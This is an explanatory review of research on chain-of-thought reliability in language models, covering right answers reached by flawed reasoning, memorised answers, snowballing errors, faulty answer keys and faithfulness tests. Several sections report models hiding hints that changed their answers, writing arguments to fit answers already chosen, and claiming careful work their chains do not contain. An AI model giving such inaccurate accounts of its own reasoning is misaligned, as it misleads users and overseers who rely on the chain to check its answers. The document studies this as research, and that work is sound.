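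Models often make unproved assumptions when asked for a largest or smallest value. For example, a model asked to find the largest area of a triangle with a perimeter of 12 may assume that the triangle is equilateral. This gives the correct answer, about 6.93, because equal sides do maximise the area. But if the model also assumes that *a* and *b* are equal when maximising *a*²*b*, where *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 3, it gets *a* = *b* = 1.5 and a value of 3.375. The true maximum is 4, at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

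The standard example of a numerical coincidence is simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, which leaves the correct value, 1/4. Crossing out the fives in 15/54 also leaves 1/4, but the correct value is 5/18. Competition questions can make such coincidences more likely. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so AIME questions often ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. In an example from Mang and colleagues, a model finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but its final answer is still right because both sums are 29.

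The moving-point problem produced a less obvious coincidence. Each round has three operations, but another solution counted each operation as a full round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. The answer was still (−7, −1), because the point returns to where it began after either two or six rounds. If the question had specified four rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 3), which is wrong.

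A miracle step has no working method behind it. In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and writes the correct value, *x* = 73, on the next line. In another, the task is to find every pair of functions that satisfies a complicated equation. The model tries two pairs and rejects both, then introduces the correct pair without deriving it. It tests that pair only for *n* = 1 and rules out all others with a miscalculation.

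Wang and colleagues sorted their false positives differently, into jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. Their annotators could disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer, so their list would leave out many of these. The categories describe what went wrong but don't explain how the model still reached the right answer. In one calculation error, a model put ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 at about 3.318, when it is about 3.847, but still gave the right final answer.

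### Did the model already have the answer?

Mang and colleagues suspected that the correct value in a miracle step came from memory. They thought the model had seen many of the problems in training and, when its derivation failed, could jump to the answer it remembered.

To test this, they made the model answer without writing a chain and collected its 64 leading answers to each problem using beam search, which extends several probable texts in parallel and keeps the best ones. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 blind guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of false positive.

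The model therefore often has some access to the right answer before it writes out its reasoning. Mang and colleagues considered three possible sources of the answer besides memory.

Flawed reasoning might reach the right answer because the problems are easy. The researchers thought this unlikely, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems on its first attempt, even with a chain of thought. That is a good argument for AIME and for OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. It is weaker for MATH-500, which supplied 50 of the 170 problems. MATH-500 consists of 500 easier competition problems, and the model could already solve 68% of them before its extra training.

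The answers might be easy to guess, as on a multiple-choice test. As evidence against this, the researchers pointed to the range of possible answers, which on OlympiadBench includes formulas, intervals and functions. However, a large range of possible answers can contain very few plausible ones. One OlympiadBench answer they list is *f*(*x*) = 1/*x*, which is among the first functions anyone would try.

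Finally, the model might use clues in the question to narrow down the options. The researchers argued that this would work much less well on OlympiadBench than on AIME, but the right answer was available at comparable rates on both. They also printed some of the 64 candidates for three AIME problems, and took the spread of the candidates as a sign that the model was drawing on knowledge related to each problem.

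Those candidates look to us more like informed guesses than memories. One problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024. The candidates include 506, 1012 and 1518, which are exactly a quarter, a half and three quarters of 2024, and 675 and 1350, which are about one third and two thirds. Another problem involves a circle of radius 13, and all but one of the 13 printed candidates are multiples of 13, including the right answer, 468. A model could produce both lists by combining numbers from the question in simple ways, without having seen the solution.

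The gap between 83% and 63% is also hard to interpret. If it is based on the 21 miracle steps in the table, it amounts to about four cases. Problems with guessable answers might also produce more miracle steps, whether or not the model has memorised them. Mang and colleagues call the link with memorisation "correlational rather than causal".

### Direct evidence of memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested memory more directly by showing models only the beginning of a problem. Given the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact question from MATH-500, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power. It then gave the right answer, 7. These are their results for Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that Mang and colleagues started from:

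| Problems | Completes the last 40% word for word | Right answer from the first 60% | Right answer from the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.8% | 31.4% | 68.0% |
| AMC | 33.7% | 31.3% | 38.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The model has clearly memorized some of the older problems. On AMC, another American competition, it did almost as well with 60% of the text as with all of it. It showed almost no sign of having memorized the two newest sets, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. Mang and colleagues used problems from the three older sources, so recall was possible for some of them. Wu and colleagues did not test the fourth source, OlympiadBench.

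This still does not show that memory produced the miracle steps. Wu and colleagues found that answers to partial problems often came with coherent chains, so a model may have memorized a good solution along with the answer. A cleaner test would repeat the direct-answer experiment on problems written after the model's training. If the right answer appeared among the 64 candidates as often as before, recall could not be the main explanation.

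Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, interfered with the suspected memory inside a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's scores on MATH-500 had risen after training with rewards that had nothing to do with the quality of its reasoning. The researchers took 128 questions that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards, and a detector flagged 79 of them as likely recall. For those, the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons in a middle layer, and 19 of the 128 right answers became wrong.

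The detector flagged none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, so the intervention could not have changed those scores. In a second experiment, which is a better control, Yan and colleagues restored parts of three middle layers to their state before the training. Accuracy on suspected recall questions from MATH-500 fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on the LiveMathBench questions they tested stayed at 70%.

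So stored answers seem to cause some right answers, at least in this model. But the first intervention left 109 of the 128 answers unchanged, and Yan and colleagues did not check whether the chains were sound. Recall is a plausible cause of miracle steps, but their experiment does not show how many it explains.

Recall may also explain silent corrections, where later steps in a chain continue as if an earlier error had never happened. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) planted errors in essential calculations and found that models sometimes recovered without mentioning the error. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes such recoveries as frequent in multi-step maths, where memorised knowledge can supply the answer. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent corrections that models made on their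 own, and found them only where the question had probably been in the training data. If that result holds more widely, silent corrections in ordinary use may come mostly from memory.

Models can take a similar shortcut on reading tasks. In a second case study from *GRACE*, the model used a memorized fact instead of the passage, and the fact happened to match the expected answer. The fact could be true, but the passage did not support it, and the same approach would produce a mistake on a passage with unusual or updated information.

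### Stronger models on 32 selected problems

To see whether larger models make the same mistakes, Mang and colleagues gave the 32 selected problems to four leading models of September 2025. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and people graded the solutions.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with a flawed chain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
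| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The way the problems were selected inflates these rates, so they don't apply to ordinary problems. The 4B model had attempted each problem 32 times, and the researchers kept only the problems it had answered correctly at least once but never with sound reasoning.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. With so few problems, GPT-5's true rate on problems like these could plausibly be from about 4% to 32%, and o4-mini's from about 28% to 69%. o4-mini also wrote very short solutions, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

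### When is a shortcut good enough?

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents long chains as trees, with branches where a model explores an alternative, goes back or checks its work. A classifier trained to predict from the tree alone whether the answer was right had an average accuracy that ranged from 71% to 77% across five models. Some chains that the classifier rated as weak still reached the right answer. These chains often contained guessing, brute-force enumeration or very late corrections.

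A chain can take an unusual form and still be sound. Enumeration, for example, is a valid proof if it covers every case. In the question about 2²⁴, no *n* above 24 can work, so a model that tests every *n* from 2 to 24 has proved its answer. The enumeration fails only if the model stops early and assumes the rest.

One of the 32 problems shows the risk of stopping early. It describes a triangle of numbers in which each row begins and ends with 1, and every other entry is one more than the sum of the two entries above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini and Claude found that a value they were tracking was the same at 21 as at 1, and claimed without proof that it repeated.

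The last digits do repeat every 20 rows, because the sum of row *n* is 2ⁿ − *n*, and the last digit of 2ⁿ repeats every four rows while the last digit of *n* repeats every ten. The 20-row cycle gives the right answer, 5. But row 7 has a sum of 121, which ends in 1 like the sum of row 1. A model that took this match as proof of a six-row cycle would have answered 1.

If only the digit matters, a shortcut is reasonable when the evidence for it is strong. Two full cycles that match digit for digit are far better evidence than a single repeated value, and a short program could settle the question by adding up all 2,023 rows. The chain should still present the pattern as a guess, since a reader may want to use the pattern for something else.

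Some problems ask only for a number, but justifying that number takes a proof. Another of the 32 problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2*a*)(2 + 2*b*)(2*a* + *b*) = 32*ab*. Claude found the pair *a* = ½, *b* = 1 by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and concluded that it was the only one. The answer is correct because the left side is always at least 32*ab* and equals it only for this pair. But Claude's failed trials couldn't rule out the infinitely many pairs it didn't try.

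A proof question asks for the reasoning itself, so a correct guess is not enough. Wang and colleagues point out that grading by the final answer does not work for proofs, which have no single final answer to compare. If the problem had asked for a proof that only one pair exists, Claude's trials would have shown that there is at least one, but not the harder part, that there are no others.

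## How can reasoning that looks sound end in a wrong answer?

The steps in a chain of thought may be valid but start from a false fact, or the model may give an answer that contradicts its own steps. An early mistake may also carry through all the later steps. Sometimes a correct answer is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

### False premises in valid arguments

Suppose a patient can't lift the front of one foot, and a model has to say which nerve is probably damaged. It reasons that the tibial nerve supplies the muscles that lift the foot, so the damage is probably to the tibial nerve. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false, because the common peroneal nerve supplies those muscles. Correcting that one fact would be enough to give the right answer.

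The false century in the Leonardo example did not change the answer, but this question asks for a specific nerve, so a premise that names the wrong nerve makes the answer wrong.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tests 14 language models on 3,076 medical questions. It includes the explanations that a smaller and a larger Qwen model wrote for the same question from an Indian medical entrance exam. Both explanations are fluent and confident, with the same length and form, but they disagree on a single anatomical fact that decides the answer. The paper describes this pattern as typical of the wrong answers among the models tested, though it gives no count.

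To tell which explanation is wrong, a reader has to know the anatomy or look it up, because checking the logic would not reveal the error. A model that learned the wrong fact may repeat it no matter how often it rechecks its steps.

### Correct steps and a different answer

LaMDA once picked the right option in its chain of thought and then gave the letter of a different one. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) reports a more systematic version of this failure, found with its Novel Operator Test.

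The test uses Boolean operators, which take two True or False values and return one. Four of the nine operators have their usual names, such as AND and OR. Another four have invented names, and the ninth, ZENT, is the familiar XOR under an invented name. Each prompt defines its operator in a table, so a model can solve the problem without having seen the name before. For example, BLIF returns True only if its first input is True and its second is False. If A is True, B is False and C is True, then A BLIF B is True, and (A BLIF B) BLIF C is False. The second expression has depth 2 because it applies the operator twice. The researchers wrote 50 problems for each operator at each depth from 1 to 10.

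Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, got 31 of the 450 problems at depth 7 wrong. Rao and colleagues report that in all 31 chains, Claude worked through the seven steps correctly and arrived at True, but then answered False.

The researchers checked this in two ways. In a second run with different inputs, Claude made 34 errors on 300 problems, and a program confirmed that the last step had correctly produced True in all 34 chains. For the original 31 errors, the researchers pasted each chain into a new conversation and asked Claude and GPT-4o what value the last step had computed. Claude gave the right value for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30. Both checks focus on the last step, so a chain with two earlier mistakes that cancelled out would pass, but this is unlikely to have happened in dozens of chains.

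It is less clear why Claude gave the wrong answer. Rao and colleagues suggest that at depth 7 the chain first becomes too long for the model to extract the answer reliably, and that the model may switch to a more cautious strategy on longer problems. Length alone can't be the reason, since their accuracy figures imply only five errors at depth 8 and three at depth 10. The prompt may have contributed. Its instructions were to answer with only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote out its steps anyway. With another prompt, which required every table lookup and then a final answer, the 34 errors fell to zero. The researchers tested a prompt that required the working, but only on GPT-4o.

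The failure also did not always recur on the same problems. When the researchers reran the depth-7 problems, Claude contradicted its own steps about 6% of the time, both at the most predictable setting for choosing tokens and at a more random one. On the 31 problems it had originally got wrong, it made the same kind of error only 46% of the time at the most predictable setting.

GPT-4o and o3-mini answered every depth-7 problem correctly, so the evidence for this failure comes mainly from one model. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models.

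A model can also reach the correct answer partway through a chain, but then open new lines of reasoning or question its assumptions too much, and never commit to the answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) calls this "overthinking". A wrong closing statement can mislead a model that reads a chain. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model given correct steps followed by a wrong answer repeated the wrong answer in 63% of trials.

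### Early mistakes that spread

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model may support an earlier mistake with false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. The paper calls this snowballing.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, the second about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models usually began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. Testing whether a large number is prime takes many steps, so the first word was little better than a guess, and the explanation then had to fit it.

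GPT-4 said, for example, that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 recognised that 13 was not a factor. Across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false supporting claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. These figures may overstate the models' ability to spot errors, because every claim they checked was false, and a model that tended to reject claims would have scored well.

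The low accuracy, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, also needs careful interpretation. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to start its answers with the wrong word could score very low.

These explanations came after the answer, so they were not chains of thought. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But snowballing still occurred in about 95% of the cases GPT-4 got wrong. In one chain, ChatGPT said there were three flights out of a city that had only two, then invented a third to complete the list.

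Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission and a correction. Current reasoning models often go back and revise, but false claims still tend to come in runs, at least in small models. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim than when it followed a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.08 in the smallest to 1.71 in the largest.

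Larger models made fewer unsupported claims, although Chakrabarti concludes from the same figures that they are less reliable. After a supported claim, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. After an unsupported claim, it fell from roughly 80% to roughly 50% (calculated from the ratios between the two rates). However, an unsupported claim raised the rate of further unsupported claims more in the larger model.

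Errors could cluster partly because difficult passages would produce several errors anyway. To test whether one error leads to the next, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the smaller model's word choices only between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. The stronger model's knowledge may account for some of the improvement, but the result suggests that runs of errors are partly avoidable.

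### Do errors have to compound?

If mistakes spread, long chains might seem bound to fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes this argument, traces it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others. If each step has a probability *e* of being wrong, then the probability that all *n* steps are right is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose that the model catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors. Only *e*(1 − *r*) of the steps then leave an error behind, so

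$$P = (1-e(1-r))^n$$

If a model makes errors at 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of them, 0.1% of steps still contain an error, and the probability that a 100-step chain has none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Steps | No repair | Nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repair doesn't stop the decline, but it lets the model go about ten times as far before reaching the same failure rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly argues that a small improvement in step accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. If accuracy per step is a constant *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*. At a 50% success rate, a model can complete 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step and 693 with 99.9%.

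The 37% figure depends on four assumptions: errors are independent, they are equally likely at every step, they are never repaired, and any one of them makes the answer wrong. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and some matter more than others.

If the average error rate stays the same, more chains are error-free when errors come in runs. At 1% per step, a 100-step chain contains one error on average. If the errors arrive in groups of five, there is only one group for every five chains, and about 82% of chains have no errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model in which each error raises the later error rate. If the rate starts at 1% and each error adds one percentage point, the average rate reaches about 2.7% by step 100. The paper did not fit this model to data. The probability of a chain with no errors is still 37%, the same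 as with a constant 1% rate, because the rate doesn't rise until the first mistake. The rise matters mainly because it makes a chain harder to correct after that mistake.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that errors concentrate in a few key places. That makes a chain's length a poor guide to whether it is correct, but it doesn't by itself make the chain reliable. If ten hard steps each have a 9.1% error rate and ninety easy ones each have a 0.1% error rate, the average is still 1%, and the probability that all 100 are right is 35%. Adding another 100 easy steps lowers the probability only to 32%, while the simple formula, which applies the 1% average to every step, predicts 13%.

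Evidence also suggests that AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many actions, don't fail at a constant rate. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compared agents to radioactive atoms, with the same chance of failing in each stretch of a task. Toby Ord later rejected this hypothesis, which was his own, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because agents fail less often as a task continues. They therefore do better on long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts. If some tasks are easier than others, the failure rate could fall without agents becoming more careful, because those still working after several hours are more likely to be on the easy tasks.

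Longer ordinary chains are often less accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became less accurate on competition maths as its chains grew very long. But a classifier given only a chain's length correctly predicted whether the answer was right just 67% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those figures are averages over several tests for each of five models. Harder problems also tend to produce longer chains, so length itself may not cause the errors.

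The assumption of no repair is clearly wrong for current models, which corrected some errors before the conclusion in the physics study. But 83 of the 107 flawed chains still ended in a wrong answer, so a repair rate of 90% would be a high estimate for those written solutions. The true repair rate could be higher than the rate in the written solutions if the models fixed other mistakes before they wrote their numbered steps.

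### When the answer key is wrong

A sound chain of thought can be marked wrong only because the answer key is faulty. Yeadon and colleagues found defective official answers to 16 of 99 physics questions. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard. A model that chose one million would be marked wrong however well it reasoned, so the researchers dropped the question.

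Nananukul and Kejriwal found similar problems in medicine. All twelve models in their main comparison missed the official answer to the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage everyday activities, is adequate on its own for judging outcomes after a stroke. The official answer is "yes", but all twelve models said "no".

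The models' agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore audited the answer keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key that Claude questioned. The audit upheld objections to 65 of the 107 keys. It judged 18 to be wrong, one to be outdated, and the other 46 questions to be ambiguous or to have an equally good alternative answer. It upheld no objections to a random sample of 60 questions that all the models had solved. No clinician reviewed the audit.

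These faults matter most for strong models, which make few other mistakes. Qwen 3.7 Plus, which had the highest score, missed about 360 of the 3,076 questions, and the 65 disputed questions make up 18% of those misses. The study graded only answers, so the model's reasoning may still have been unsound on some of the 65.

A wrong answer key can also make sound reasoning look faulty. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 physics chains with correct answers and no errors, and told seven models that a different, wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of chains in which the models reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models marked a sound step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong.

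### Why fluent text misleads readers

A person usually needs some knowledge of medicine to write a clear, orderly explanation of a medical question, but a language model can write in that style whether or not it has the facts right. Chakrabarti found that models became less certain about the next token when they began a false claim, but that uncertainty halved within a single token. Their disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. The words after a mistake can therefore read as smoothly as the words before it.

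Readers may also miss an error if they check only whether each line follows from the last. The argument about the tibial nerve would pass that check. In a snowballed explanation, the false claims support one another, so their consistency may even make the explanation more convincing.

There is little direct evidence about human readers. Ye and Durrett worried about people's trust in convincing explanations but did not measure it. In the pilot for the physics study, annotators rated each chain's coherence and looked for errors. They gave the same coherence rating in 92% of 103 judgements, which provided almost no information, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question. The annotators' search for specific false steps was much more useful.

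That result suggests that how coherent a chain seems is a poor guide to whether it is flawed, but it doesn't show that the annotators believed the flawed chains. They knew they were looking for errors and had the expertise to find some. To measure how much a fluent explanation misleads ordinary readers, researchers would have to show people the same wrong answers with and without the explanation and compare how many they accept.

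## Does the answer depend on what the chain says?

A reader who has checked every step of a sound chain can trust its conclusion, even if the model reached it some other way, because the steps themselves support it. But most readers only skim the steps for mistakes, find none, and become more confident in the answer. Whether that added confidence is justified depends largely on whether the model used those steps to reach the answer.

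Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. If its answers depend on the steps in its chains, mistakes in the steps will make many answers wrong, so chains with no apparent mistakes will be more common behind right answers. Suppose a reader finds nothing wrong with 90% of the chains behind right answers and 30% of those behind wrong ones. If a chain passes this check, the probability that its answer is right rises from 70% to about 88%. But the model's answer might instead be determined before it writes the steps, which are then written to fit. If 90% of those chains pass whether the answer is right or wrong, passing the check leaves the probability at 70%.

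Researchers tell the two cases apart by adding a hint to the question, asking it the other way round, or altering the chain, and then seeing what changes.

### Hints that chains leave out

In a hint test, a model answers a question twice, once as written and once with a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." If the hint changes the answer to B, the researchers check whether the chain mentions the hint.

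*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts they attributed an answer to an authority, and in others they arranged the worked examples so that the position of the right option revealed it. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains gave other reasons.

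In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain was not a sign of a more complete account.

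Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of their chains. For DeepSeek-R1 the rate was about 75%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59% for R1 in a similar test, and 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Reasoning models seem to disclose hints much more often than ordinary ones, but R1's rate depends on the hints and on what counts as mentioning them. When Young classified the same 10,276 chains in three ways, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In another study that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers gave R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

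A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the long chains but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to users after them. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that the answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, someone who reads only the answer would usually not find out about the hint.

### One question asked both ways

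*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses ordinary questions with no hint added. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it answered "no". By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model answered "no" again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

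Either chain might convince a reader who saw only that one, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering "no" and generated an argument for that answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten chains for each question. The researchers flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions, and the errors went in the same direction. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after the researchers removed more questions that a model could reasonably read in two ways.

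The test can detect a bias only if it changes the answer, so a rate of 0.04% doesn't mean that the other 99.96% of chains were faithful. A model that knows which of two films came out first will answer both versions of the question correctly, whether or not its answers depended on the chain.

Another, more innocent explanation for the flagged pairs might be that a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls. In the typical model, 52% of the flagged pairs involved changed facts but the same argument. For instance, a model might give different release dates for the same film in its two answers. But in 18% of pairs only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain.

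The same researchers looked for illogical shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for *n* = 1. It then tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the chain contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

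When the researchers had models try such problems again, shortcuts appeared in 65% of the new attempts, compared with 18.8% overall. Reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers. The shortcuts are harder to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. The model may have known or guessed the answer and written the chain to hide this, or it may have generalised from one failed case. If it generalised, the chain records a bad method fairly accurately, except for the claim that the work was careful. The paper concludes that a chain is more useful for discounting a doubtful answer than for certifying a good one.

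### Changing the chain itself

Neither test shows that the steps had no effect on the answer. A hint may lead a model to write a one-sided argument, and the argument may then lead to the answer. A model that leans towards "yes" may write a false date that implies "yes". Researchers have to change the text to find out whether the answer depends on it.

Sometimes a large change to the chain doesn't change the answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) describes a science question about a star. In the original chain, the star used up its hydrogen and became cooler, which supported option A. In the altered chain, the star gained hydrogen and became hotter, but the model still answered A. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) reports a related failure, in which tiny changes to a question made the model's reasoning wrong while its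 answer stayed correct.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an early study, cut chains short and planted mistakes in them. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task. Answers depended most on the chain in two tests, AQuA and LogiQA, possibly because the models could not do those tasks well without writing steps.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested that idea more directly. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, for instance by inserting the claim that "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

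| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Altered chains that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often the planted error led to a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the model usually continued with the correct reasoning despite the error. The same pattern held within MMLU, where the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts category.

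As Jia and Mu point out, the comparison in the table is flawed because they altered numbers and arithmetic signs in GSM8K but wording in the other two. They therefore tried the missing combinations. Wording changes on GSM8K led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, while number changes on a multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard did so in 64.5%. In their statistical model of all the results, task difficulty accounted for nearly all of the explained variation, and the kind of change accounted for less than 1%.

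That seems too strong. On the arithmetic task and two others, wording changes had produced wrong answers in only 19% to 24% of cases. Switching to numbers roughly tripled the rate on the arithmetic task. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard may also be too high. People who reread one group of its wrong answers judged that the model had ignored the planted error in 40% of them. Difficulty still looks like the most important factor, but an error does more damage if the next step has to use it.

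Larger models resist such errors better. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a solution to a GSM8K problem, sometimes with a false equation in it, and had them finish it. They used 100 problems for each kind of change, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Model | Accuracy after a correct beginning | Accuracy after a false equation |
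|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of his buttons. The researchers changed the total in the chain from 56 to 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo, recalculated and got the right answer.

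von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, worked with nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They altered the models' own chains on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters and even passages from Wikipedia, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases the majority of the continuations still reached the right answer. The models often expressed doubt straight after the insertion. One responded to a false rule about multiplying by nine with "Wait, no, that's not quite right."

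The reasoning models' answers depended on the tone of the chain as well as its logic. Accuracy fell most consistently when the researchers had another model paraphrase the chain so far, which kept the content but removed hedges and second thoughts. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in normal chains, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. When the paraphrase came early, most of the models compared also wrote chains about 60% shorter.

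A model that recovers from a false step may still be using its chain. If it writes "wait", names the mistake and recalculates, it must have taken the false step into account. A silent recovery is better evidence that the altered step didn't matter. Even then, the model may have used the question and the earlier steps to redo the work in the text that followed, so its answer may still depend on the rest of the chain.

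### How many steps matter?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored every step separately. They made small changes to the numbers in a step, had the model answer at once, and measured how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score of a step is the average size of the two movements:

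$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\,\right)$$

The second measurement accounts for steps that repeat or check earlier work. If a model has already found that 28 divided by 2 is 14, checking the division changes nothing. The check is useful only if the first result was wrong, so the researchers introduce errors into the earlier results and see whether the model follows the check.

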